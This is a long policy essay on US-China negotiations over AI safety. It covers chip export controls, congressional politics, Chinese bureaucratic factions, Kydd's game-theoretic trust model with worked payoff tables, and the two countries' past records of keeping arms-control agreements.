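A hawk can accept that controls only delay powerful Chinese AI and still think the delay worthwhile. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, an extra year could let American companies learn to control them before Chinese companies build their own. The benefit depends on whether the American companies would spend that year on safety or just on moving further ahead, and Brundage and Werner's worries about how Beijing would react still apply during the delay.

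Nobody has settled how much time strict controls could gain. McGuire's estimate of an eight-month gap comes from a period when Chinese companies could rent chips abroad and legally buy some. The November rule is a better test, but its effects on new Chinese models will take time to appear.

### Congress and the public after the midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January. The shift may change chip policy less than usual, because senators from both parties had pressed Lutnick over Megaspeed. Cotton asked him to investigate the company in October 2025, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later accused his department of delaying "action on repeated national security warnings".

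The Democrats' main gain is control of the committees, which can issue subpoenas. Republicans had already shown some willingness to use that power against Trump's cabinet. At the start of December Lutnick pulled out of a Senate Banking Committee hearing on chip exports, and two Republican senators threatened to compel him to attend. The White House then said he would testify later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Lutnick Backs Out Of Nvidia Hearing, Then Backs In* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to chair it from January. In July she complained that the Commerce Department had stopped adding companies to the Entity List.

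Passing laws will be harder. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and bills that do not pass before the new Congress begins have to start again. The House has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. The November rule already does much of what the bill would do, but Trump could suspend it by himself, whereas repealing a law would take another vote in Congress. Senators are considering other proposals to track chips and align allies' restrictions with American ones. Ricketts's MEGA Act, which would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days, has lost most of its purpose now that the company is on the list.

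A law on advanced AI would matter more for the incident channel, which needs Washington to have authority over US companies. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would provide some of that authority by requiring developers to put their most advanced models through federal testing before release.

Because of the election, Trump would have to win over Democratic leaders as well as Republican hawks to secure an agreement with China. His reputation as a hawk may reassure some Republicans, but it gives Democrats no reason to hand him a diplomatic victory. Some Democrats also want tighter chip controls and could demand them in return for their votes. A treaty would still need many Republican votes.

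Hawks and doves can both cite public opinion. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety even if that slowed development. But the question was about American rules, and people who support them may still doubt that China would honor a deal.

Support for limits could also come from the populist right, which Hausenloy described as influential among Trump's voters but weak inside the government. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson have both warned about superintelligence, and Carlson asked why the country should not "just blow up the data centers". Many on the populist right also oppose a new cold war with China. They have not organised to lobby for an agreement with Beijing, but Trump could probably win their support for an agreement more easily by presenting it as protection for American workers and families than as a new international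 institution.

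## Factions and ministries in Beijing

Policy disputes in Beijing seldom become public. Chinese ministers do not go on television to accuse each other of delay, as Bessent did with the US Commerce Department. Outsiders therefore infer disputes from each institution's powers, published texts, appointments and dismissals, and Track 2 meetings, where experts talk without formally representing their governments.

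### What outsiders can know

The most solid evidence about Beijing's agencies is their institutional powers. These are mostly public and change slowly, so they are a good guide to what an agency could obstruct. They are a weaker guide to what its officials want, which analysts usually guess from the agency's job.

Published texts are strong evidence of official policy, but outsiders can infer little from a lack of public dissent. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, reports that censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised a planned national digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors do allow complaints about AI fraud and lost jobs. Readers of the Chinese press can therefore learn much about public worries over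 automation, but almost nothing about whether anyone senior opposes the talks with Washington.

Xi's appointments give some indication of his priorities, but dismissals are hard to interpret. In March 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences dropped Liu Guozhi from its list of members, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Liu had run the armed forces' science and technology commission until 2021. His removal came during a wider military purge, and no public evidence connects it to a dispute over AI.

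Track 2 meetings are the most direct way for foreigners to learn how Chinese experts reason. But the people who attend mostly favour contact, know that their remarks will be repeated elsewhere, and cannot commit the government to anything. Taken as a whole, the evidence is good enough to show which bodies could obstruct an agreement, but not to identify individual Chinese officials as hawks or doves.

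### The bodies with a stake

The aims in this table are inferences, mostly from the mandates that Asia Society describes.

| Body | What its officials probably want from talks | What they could obstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Recognition of China as a maker of global rules | The wording of public commitments |
| Commerce ministry | Relief from American export controls | The trade talks that now include AI, by retaliating |
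| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | A free hand in policing online content | Any foreign part in testing Chinese models |
| Industry and planning ministries | No brake on computing capacity | Limits on chips and data centres |
| Science ministry | Access to foreign research | Scientific exchanges, but little else |
| State security and public security ministries | Warning of attacks on Chinese networks | The content of incident reports; visits by inspectors |
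| People's Liberation Army (PLA) | Fewer accidental clashes, with its own AI left alone | Any military commitment |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Contact with foreign specialists and an official role | Nothing formally |

The foreign ministry publicly represents China in AI diplomacy, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other ministries. Its diplomats prefer to work through the United Nations. Asked on 28 September whether the new AI dialogue followed the American model, spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should be the "main channel", though China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*. The same day, the commerce ministry presented the dialogue as a result of the trade talks between He Lifeng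 and Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two statements are compatible, but each ministry described the arrangement in which it has the most influence.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over AI companies, which must pass its security assessment and register with it before they offer a chatbot to the public. If the two governments agreed that developers must test models before release, the CAC could probably enforce that rule in China with its existing powers. No American agency could do the same in the United States. But the CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's propaganda department, and Wang argues that Beijing treats ideological control as a core part of AI safety. An official assessment may cover what a chatbot tells users about Tiananmen as well as whether it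 helps them make a pathogen. CAC officials therefore have a reason to keep American experts away from the tests.

Officials who plan China's industry may not want American chips as much as Chinese AI companies do. The industry ministry helps set the rules on whether state bodies may buy foreign AI chips, and the planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission, coordinates the effort to build a domestic supply. Large imports of Nvidia chips would help AI companies train models but take customers from Chinese chipmakers. The planning ministry can also override the commerce ministry in sensitive cases. Washington might therefore get less restraint in return for relaxing export controls than the commerce ministry's complaints suggest.

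The incident channel is difficult for the security services because of what an alert would reveal. Suppose an AI agent built in China broke into a hospital network in Ohio. A useful alert would identify the model, its operator and the software flaw it had exploited. Chinese intelligence officers might be using the same flaw, or might not want to admit that they had been watching the operator. America's National Security Agency, which also defends and attacks networks, would face the same choice about what to disclose if the agent were American. Early alerts from either country will probably be vague.

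The PLA publicly endorses dialogue. In September 2026 Defence Minister Dong Jun told the Xiangshan Forum, a defence conference in Beijing, that countries should "actively engage in security dialogues" on AI, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*. But Dong is the armed forces' chief diplomat and does not command them. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says the PLA has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents. Requiring a person to approve each step would reduce some of that speed.

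The PLA also has its own channels to the Pentagon. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met during the week of the Shenzhen summit to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. If the promise of human involvement that Bessent announced is to become binding, officers will have to work out its terms, and they are more likely to do so in meetings like these than in trade talks.

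CnAISDA is the nearest Chinese equivalent to a national AI safety institute. Its backers, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the governance scholar Xue Lan, unveiled it in February 2025 as a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The network doesn't test models itself, but several of its members do. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body, and the leading US companies give it access to their models. This mismatch makes it hard to pair up technical staff, and one CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List. Chinese ministries can ignore the network, but they would need its members' skills to carry out any testing agreement.

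### What He Lifeng's lead changes

A departmental head from the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation at Geneva in 2024. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and a member of the Politburo, the party's top two dozen or so officials, who oversees trade negotiations and finance and still has allies in the planning ministry. If he promised Bessent that rare earths would keep flowing in return for a pause in chip controls, he could probably keep that promise.

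A promise about AI itself would take He Lifeng outside his responsibilities. Two members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top leadership group, outrank him and share much of the relevant work. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and for cyberspace, the second of which oversees the CAC. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice-premier, is responsible for economic planning and science policy. On 13 October Ding discussed the development and governance of AI with a group of foreign executives and scholars that included Apple's Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Ding also invited them to support the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a body that China has launched in Shanghai. One meeting is thin evidence, but it suggests that He's role in the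 American talks has not made him the leadership's main voice on AI. The armed forces answer to Xi himself, who chairs the Central Military Commission.

Before He took the lead, Asia Society blamed the weakness of earlier talks on an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where powerful officials cannot evaluate a model and the people who can have little power. He's appointment adds authority but not expertise. Asia Society suggests watching whether the delegation adds Zeng Yi, a respected scientist who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Adding a CAC official or PLA officer would be an even better sign, because either could help carry out what the delegation agreed.

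His lead also makes it harder to separate safety from chips. While the trade negotiators were preparing the November round on AI, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the American rule on overseas data centres, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported. The negotiators were therefore likely to bring the rule into the round.

### Arms control as a struggle

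According to McGuire, leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. In their view, the leading country proposes a limit once it has done most of what the limit would forbid, so it gives up little, while the country behind has to stop halfway. Inspections also hurt the weaker side more, because its few weapons are safer if nobody knows where they are.

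When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, China was about a year from testing its first nuclear bomb, and Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud. Its suspicion had some basis, because President Kennedy had told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leadership would help stop the Chinese programme.

McGuire adds that PLA strategists see the Soviet Union as a warning because they believe its concessions in arms talks weakened its position and contributed to its decline. They can point to the 1987 missile treaty, under which Moscow destroyed more than twice as many missiles as Washington. But Moscow kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, and a failing economy and national independence movements did far more to bring down the Soviet state. McGuire does not name the strategists or their writings, so it is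 unclear from his account how many officers agree with them and whether Xi does.

Anyone who holds this theory would see a cap on compute as a trap, because it would freeze China's position while American companies have far more chips. McGuire's plan to widen the American lead until Beijing accepts limits would seem to confirm their suspicion. The PLA strategists would advise a weaker country to catch up first and negotiate later. China's nuclear policy fits this advice better than it fits McGuire's expectation, since Beijing has refused to join American and Russian limits while expanding its much smaller arsenal.

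McGuire also thinks Chinese leaders distrust arms control partly because they never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. But they had a nuclear scare in 1969, when border fighting with the Soviet Union made them fear a Soviet strike and senior leaders left Beijing. They responded with border talks, a huge programme of shelters and, soon after, an opening to Washington, but not with arms control. A serious AI accident might likewise lead Beijing to enter talks without making it more favourable to limits.

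### Those who fear losing control of AI

Chinese officials have publicly recognised the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI. Xi devoted one of the four main parts of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to safety and said AI must always stay under human control, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers loss of control as well as misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI had published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* two months earlier.

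Regulators backed the standards committee's document, so it is better evidence of government thinking than the laboratory's framework. The framework shows what some leading scientists take seriously, as do the statements on "red lines" for AI that Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, another prominent Tsinghua scientist, have signed with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

An essay by Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua, makes one of the fuller recent cases for talks. Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in each government and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI cyber operations. Later, technical staff from the two sides would compare how they test models. Xiao cites as one example the July break-in at Hugging Face, which an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain. Xiao also mildly criticises Beijing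 for calling for technical talks without publishing an agenda.

American hawks will notice that Xiao also asks Washington to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of talks, which would suit China's commerce ministry. The concern about safety can still be sincere. Technical staff find it harder to meet when their governments are trading sanctions. The data-centre rule came out less than two weeks before the round that has no known result, though no public evidence connects the two.

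A more serious difficulty is that none of these texts accepts a limit on what China may build. An official who fears losing control of AI could supervise Chinese companies more closely without an agreement with the United States. "Human control" can also mean control by the party. These scientists and officials have made accidents a respectable subject for talks, but that does not yet make them advocates of arms control.

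### What an earlier generation of experts achieved

China has had a community of arms-control experts before. It had very few specialists when it joined the Conference on Disarmament, the main multilateral forum in Geneva, in 1980. By the mid-1990s it had experts in its nuclear weapons laboratories, the foreign ministry and several research institutes, and some of them met American scientists regularly.

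The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked in *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) whether China's growing participation in arms control reflected learning or adaptation. He used "adaptation" for a change of tactics by leaders whose view of the world stays the same, and "learning" for a change in the view itself, such as coming to believe that a rival's security can add to one's own. The difference shows only when an agreement would reduce a country's relative power, because leaders who had only adapted would then hold back. Johnston found mostly adaptation. China had joined many agreements in the 1980s and early 1990s, but few of them restricted its own forces.

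The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was harder for China to accept. China had carried out about 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave American designers with far more data. During the negotiations, Beijing asked for an exception for "peaceful" explosions, a demand it later dropped, and helped secure a rule that 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. It kept testing until July 1996, then announced a moratorium and signed the treaty in September.

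In his later book *Social States* (2008), Johnston argued that threats and rewards could not fully explain why China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He attributed the decision in large part to concern for China's image, because refusing would have isolated it among countries whose good opinion it wanted. The arms-control specialists mattered partly because they could explain this risk of isolation to the leadership. A sceptic could reply that China signed because it had finished the tests it most needed. Both explanations may be true. China has never ratified the treaty, and neither has the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999.

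Evan Medeiros's study of China's nuclear and missile technology exports, *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), found a larger role for American pressure. Sanctions and inducements pushed Beijing to tighten its policy. In 1997, for example, while seeking access to American civilian reactors, Beijing promised not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. Pressure achieved less on missile exports, which Chinese officials linked to American arms sales to Taiwan. Over time, more Chinese officials came to see some of the new rules as good for China.

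These findings give McGuire's strategy some support, since pressure did change Chinese policy. But in Medeiros's cases, the pressure came with something Beijing wanted and concerned sales to other countries more than China's own strength. On the test ban, where China's own weapons were at stake, an audience of many governments seems to have mattered. The AI dialogue has no such audience, because the two governments meet in private and few other countries will know if Beijing refuses a limit. The foreign ministry's preference for the UN may be more useful to American doves than it looks.

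Today's scientists also start from a weaker position. Many of the earlier experts worked inside the nuclear weapons programme and could tell the leadership with authority what it could safely give up. Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao have no comparable role in the PLA. They may have less time than the earlier community, which took about 15 years to develop.

### Would central control make Beijing a better partner?

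Some people expect Beijing to be the more reliable partner once Xi has made a decision. He doesn't need a Senate vote, and Chinese companies have learned not to resist. Wang cites Jack Ma, the Alibaba founder, who largely disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators, and the AI company Manus, whose executives the authorities barred from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. If Xi told Chinese developers to report serious incidents, few would challenge the order in court. In Putnam's terms, China should be less prone than the United States to involuntary defection, in which a government intends to keep an agreement but cannot.

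That advantage depends on the central government knowing what happens at lower levels. In 2003 officials concealed how far SARS had spread in Beijing's hospitals until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told the foreign press. A laboratory director whose model had escaped its test environment would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and the government cannot warn Washington of an accident it has not heard about. Rivalry between agencies could delay a report even after someone had made it.

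Central control does not prevent voluntary defection, because a leader who can impose an agreement alone can also abandon it. Jessica Weeks showed in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that autocrats can make credible threats when other powerful people at home could punish them for backing down. The same should apply to promises. But her argument is weakest for leaders who have concentrated power in themselves, as Xi has done since he removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018.

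The lack of independent critics makes a broken promise harder to notice as well as to punish. If an American company secretly broke a rule on testing, an employee might tell a journalist or a senator, and a court might order the company to hand over its records. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation could expect treatment like Lao Dongyan's, or worse. Wang also concludes that Beijing's unified position in negotiations should not be mistaken for public agreement. In a KPMG survey she cites, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans, but few Chinese had been free to hear opposing views.

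American critics who would expose a breach by Washington help Beijing, but they can also persuade the next president to leave the agreement. Chinese negotiators have to worry more that a later president will abandon an American promise, while American negotiators have to worry more that China could break a promise without their finding out. Beijing could ease the American worry a little by publishing a regulation that requires Chinese companies to report serious AI incidents. The regulation would not prove compliance, but both Cai Qi's and He Lifeng's sides of the system would have to consent to it, and thousands of company employees would know what it required.

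## How much trust an agreement needs

Each government can sign an agreement on AI without being certain that the other will comply, as long as it thinks compliance is likely enough. How likely it must be depends on what that government could gain and lose. A hawk who says that nobody can trust Beijing is therefore making two claims that evidence can bear on, one about how likely China is to comply and one about how much the United States would lose if it didn't.

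The political scientist Andrew Kydd built the standard model of this problem. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) examines when two states that cannot read each other's intentions can still reassure each other. Kydd calls a state trustworthy if it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other's restraint, and untrustworthy if it prefers to exploit. Each state knows its own type but can only guess at its rival's. Trustworthiness in this sense does not depend on friendliness, so a government could detest the United States and still be trustworthy if it feared an unrestrained race more than it wanted to win one.

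### The trust threshold

Suppose the two countries agree to cap the compute either may use to train a single model. The table gives illustrative payoffs for a trustworthy government, relative to having no agreement.

| | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Government complies | +2 | −2 |
| Government cheats | +1 | 0 |

If t is the chance that the rival complies, then on average complying is worth 2t − 2(1 − t), or 4t − 2, and cheating is worth t. Complying is therefore better only if t is above 2/3, the trust threshold for this agreement. A government that puts the chance at 60% does better to cheat, even though it would prefer that both sides complied.

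A trustworthy rival may also cheat out of fear. If American officials think there is an 80% chance that China is trustworthy and an 80% chance that a trustworthy China would dare to comply, t is only 64%. Each side needs to trust the other and to believe that the other trusts it.

Making the agreement smaller does not by itself reduce the trust it needs. If every number in the table shrinks tenfold, a government risks only 0.2 by complying, but it also stands to gain only 0.2, and the threshold stays at 2/3. An official who rejects a cap because he expects China to cheat has the same reason to reject one a tenth as important.

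Early detection lowers the threshold. If a government discovers a breach soon enough to cut its loss from 2 to 0.5, complying is worth 2.5t − 0.5, and the threshold falls to 1/3. The government can then sensibly comply even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat.

Detection can also change what the rival wants. An untrustworthy government gains 2 by cheating on a government that complies and 1 when both comply, the reverse of a trustworthy government's payoffs. If early discovery cuts the gain from cheating to 0.5, the untrustworthy government also does better when both comply. Verification can therefore make an agreement possible between governments that trust each other very little.

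### How large a first step should be

Small steps become useful when a larger agreement depends on them. In a two-stage version of Kydd's model, the governments first decide whether to comply with a scaled-down agreement, and each sees what the other did before deciding about the full one. A trustworthy government will accept more risk in the first stage than it would for the small agreement alone, because complying can also lead to the full agreement. An untrustworthy government has to choose between cheating in the first stage and complying so that it can gain more by cheating in the second.

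The next table applies the same payoffs to both stages. It assumes that each government sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is trustworthy, that only trustworthy rivals keep the first promise, and that the governments go on to the main agreement if both keep it. The figures are average payoffs over the two stages.

| First step, as a share of the main agreement | Trustworthy government | Untrustworthy government |
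|---|---|---|
| 20% | Complies (0.53, against 0.07 for cheating) | Complies (0.47, against 0.13 for cheating) |
| 50% | Complies (0.33, against 0.17 for cheating) | Cheats (0.33, against 0.17 for complying) |
| 100% | Cheats (0.33, against 0 for complying) | Cheats (0.67, against −0.33 for complying) |

If the first step is half the full size, only a trustworthy government wants to comply, so compliance shows which type it is. The same is true of any first step between 40% and about 67% of the full size. At 20%, an untrustworthy government also wants to comply, so compliance no longer distinguishes the two types. At 100%, even a trustworthy government is too afraid to comply.

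Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however much they distrust each other at the start. But the range of suitable sizes narrows as trust falls. If each government sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is trustworthy, the first step has to be between about 10.5% and 11.8% of the size of the main agreement, and no negotiator could measure the stakes of an AI agreement that precisely.

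In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player was given the payoffs of either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy player, and was told only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which ranged from one in three to two in three. The first round was worth between a fifth and twice as much as the second.

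As the model predicts, pairs of trustworthy players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were in the middle of the range. But they cooperated much less often than it predicts, in just over 40% of cases at the best stakes and in 54% when the odds of a trustworthy partner were also high. When those odds were low, 60 to 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at mid-range stakes.

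Excessive pessimism explains part of the shortfall. Trustworthy players defected in the first round 43% of the time even when they would have done better to cooperate. In one such case, cooperating was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65. The players who defected were also worse at guessing their partner's type. Offensive realists, a group of international relations scholars, argue that states must always assume the worst of each other. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people do assume the worst, though the situation does not force them to.

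Officials might judge a rival more carefully than the students in the experiment did, and unlike the students, they can talk to it and inspect it. They may also have hawkish colleagues who punish them for optimism. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a failed first step between Washington and Beijing as proof that either side acted in bad faith.

### What a kept promise reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the effect of a single kept promise on trust. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is trustworthy. China then keeps a promise that trustworthy states would keep 95% of the time and untrustworthy ones 60% of the time. Among 100 trustworthy and 100 untrustworthy states, 155 would keep the promise, 95 of them trustworthy. The official should now think there is about a 61% chance (95/155) that China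 is trustworthy.

If untrustworthy states would keep the promise only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 95 in 115, or about 83%. If a trustworthy China would comply with the main agreement and an untrustworthy one would not, only keeping the harder promise would raise the official's confidence in China's compliance above the threshold of 2/3.

Easy promises reveal more when a state breaks them. A broken promise of the first kind would lower the official's estimate from 50% to about 11%, because trustworthy states almost never break such promises.

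A hawk who started at 20% would reach only about 54% after seeing China keep the harder promise. If the threshold were 2/3, he would still expect to gain more from cheating than from complying. But he could support keeping an agreement in which early detection had lowered the threshold to 1/3. Hawks and doves can therefore support the same agreement even if they disagree about China's intentions.

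A long record of keeping easy promises is less reassuring than its length suggests. Two kept promises would raise the official's estimate from 50% to about 71% if each were an independent test. But a government that was behaving well so it could later cheat on something bigger would keep both, so the second would add almost no evidence to the first.

### Promises that states would have kept anyway

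States comply with most of their treaties, usually without any threat of punishment. Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars took this as a sign that breaches are mostly accidents or misunderstandings, which governments can resolve by consulting each other. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) objected that states mostly choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They compared this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has stopped playing difficult music.

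They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they suggested comparing the treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the earlier trend. In terms of Bayes' rule, even an untrustworthy state would probably keep a shallow agreement.

The SALT agreements on long-range missiles look shallow by this standard. The 1972 agreement froze the number of land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both governments later broadly observed SALT II without ratifying it, but Downs and colleagues point out that its terms left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The 2024 Lima promise on nuclear launches, which required little of either government, is probably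 shallower still.

Deeper agreements are also more tempting to break. Downs and colleagues modelled a deal in which two countries cut their tariffs and each can respond to cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-round suspension could sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. In the compute example, if the gain from cheating while the other side complies rose from 1 to 1.5, the trust threshold would rise from 67% to 80%.

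Their most useful arms control case is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which they describe as both the most ambitious such agreement and the one with the most violations. The United States missed most of Japan's breaches, and domestic politics discouraged a response to those it knew about. Early detection would not have helped much, because it reduces the loss from being cheated only if the government acts on what it finds.

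The missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War are the main counterexamples, because they were deep but had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system had changed so much that its earlier build-up was no longer a fair comparison. That is reasonable for the Soviet Union, but the same reasoning would let them count almost any deep agreement as shallow once a government had changed its mind. Their argument shows that a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of trustworthiness, but it leaves open whether a particular state would keep a harder promise.

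### Rising powers, new leaders and factions

In Kydd's model, a state's type and the balance of power never change. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state's intentions are especially hard to judge because a hostile one has good reason to cooperate until it is stronger. In the early 2000s, China mostly worked within US-led institutions, but American observers knew that even a hostile China might have done so to avoid containment.

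American hawks can discount Chinese restraint on AI while China is behind and still wants foreign chips, because China might be pretending. This argument is weaker against promises that would slow China's attempt to catch up, since a hostile rising state would be reluctant to keep them. Beijing may find American conduct easier to interpret, because a country in the lead has less need to pretend.

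Beijing has more reason to worry about the next president. Suppose Chinese officials are 83% confident in the current American leadership and would be only 50% confident in a successor. If they see an even chance that the successor will take over before the agreement has produced its benefits, their overall confidence falls to about 66%, just below the threshold. Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown found that political polarisation in the United States weakens foreign confidence in its commitments whichever party governs, according to Oxford DPIR's *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*.

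A leader can make a threat more believable by staking his reputation on it, but Yoder notes that this works less well for promises of restraint. In experiments, the public has punished leaders less for breaking such a promise than for backing down from a threat, or has not punished them at all. A president who abandoned an AI agreement with China might even win praise from hawks.

Factions make a state's record harder to interpret. A trustworthy government might control its ministries and companies so poorly that it keeps only 70% of its promises, while an untrustworthy one keeps 60%. A rival that sees a 50% chance that the government is trustworthy would then raise that estimate only to 54% after a kept promise and lower it only to 43% after a broken one. The rival learns little either way, and it still has to fear a breach that the other government's leaders did not order.

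### When a well-meaning state would cheat

A race for a decisive lead is a more serious problem for the model. If the winner could keep its lead for good, a government might lose 10 instead of 2 from being cheated, and the trust threshold would rise from 67% to about 91%.

The gain from cheating would rise as well. If it went from 1 to 3, a government would do better to cheat even if it were certain its rival would comply. It might want only to make sure that nobody could ever dominate it. Even then, it would be untrustworthy on this issue by Kydd's definition, though it might keep an agreement on testing models for biological risks.

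But the leaders of that government might think that whoever won the race would be unable to control the resulting AI. They would then value victory less than mutual restraint and have little reason to cheat. Whether Washington and Beijing can trust each other therefore depends partly on what their leaders believe about the technology, and those beliefs could change after a new model or a serious accident. If either side believes it could gain a decisive lead, verification will help only if it exposes a breach before that lead becomes permanent.

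## What each country's record of keeping agreements shows

Officials in Washington and Beijing can roughly judge how likely the other government is to keep an AI agreement by looking at how it has kept earlier ones. American hawks think China's record is bad. McGuire calls its record of keeping arms-control commitments "poor", though he gives no examples. Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat", and point to its conduct under trade agreements. Chinese officials reply by listing the treaties that Washington has left.

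The two complaints are about different acts, withdrawing from a treaty and secretly violating it. A government that gives the required notice can withdraw legally, but its partner has reason to fear withdrawal as well as violation. A secret violation removes the partner's protection while it still believes it is protected. A lawful withdrawal comes with a warning, usually of six months, but the partner may be unable to take back what it has already given up. If Beijing let American inspectors into its data centres for two years and Washington then withdrew, the inspectors would still know what they had seen.

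The evidence is also uneven. Washington announces when it leaves a treaty, and nobody disputes the facts. Most claims about secret Chinese breaches come from the US State Department, which publishes an annual compliance report. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition for accusing others on little evidence while the Trump administration was abandoning agreements. The reports are still useful because the officials who write them distinguish what they think they know from what only worries them.

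### Biological weapons and the missing inspectors

The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme is the standard example of large-scale cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty that opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

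The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official custodians, along with the United States and Britain. Around the time it joined, it was setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons work. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. For more than a decade, Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

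American officials raised suspicions within a year and formally accused Moscow in 1984, but they badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Nobody now seriously disputes the breach, and the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* treats it as established. Some Soviet scientists later said they assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The treaty's lack of inspections therefore helped to cause the cheating as well as hide it, because Washington had no way to show them that it had really stopped.

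The Soviet government had less success hiding violations that the Americans could observe. In 1983 US satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited it. Moscow denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down.

China joined the biological weapons treaty in 1984. The U.S. State Department (2025) judges that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, and says it reportedly made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the germs that cause anthrax, plague and other diseases. If so, China broke the treaty for its first few years as a member. Every year since 1989, it has filed the declaration that members promised each other, but it has never mentioned the programme or the two places where American officials think it made the weapons.

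The department claims much less about the present. It says that research on toxins at Chinese military medical institutes "raises concern", and that it lacks the information to tell whether China ever destroyed what it had. By contrast, it says outright that Russia is violating the treaty and that the Soviet programme "was absorbed, not dismantled". A hawk who cites the report as proof that China has biological weapons today overstates the department's claims.

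China has done little to settle the matter. According to The Washington Times (2021), its officials missed a planned video meeting on the subject in 2020 and blamed technical problems. They refused to meet again in 2021, according to The Washington Times (2022). But Washington also helped keep compliance with the treaty impossible to verify. In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheating and expose American companies' secrets. That year the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb for defensive research, which some American officials feared was itself a breach of the treaty.

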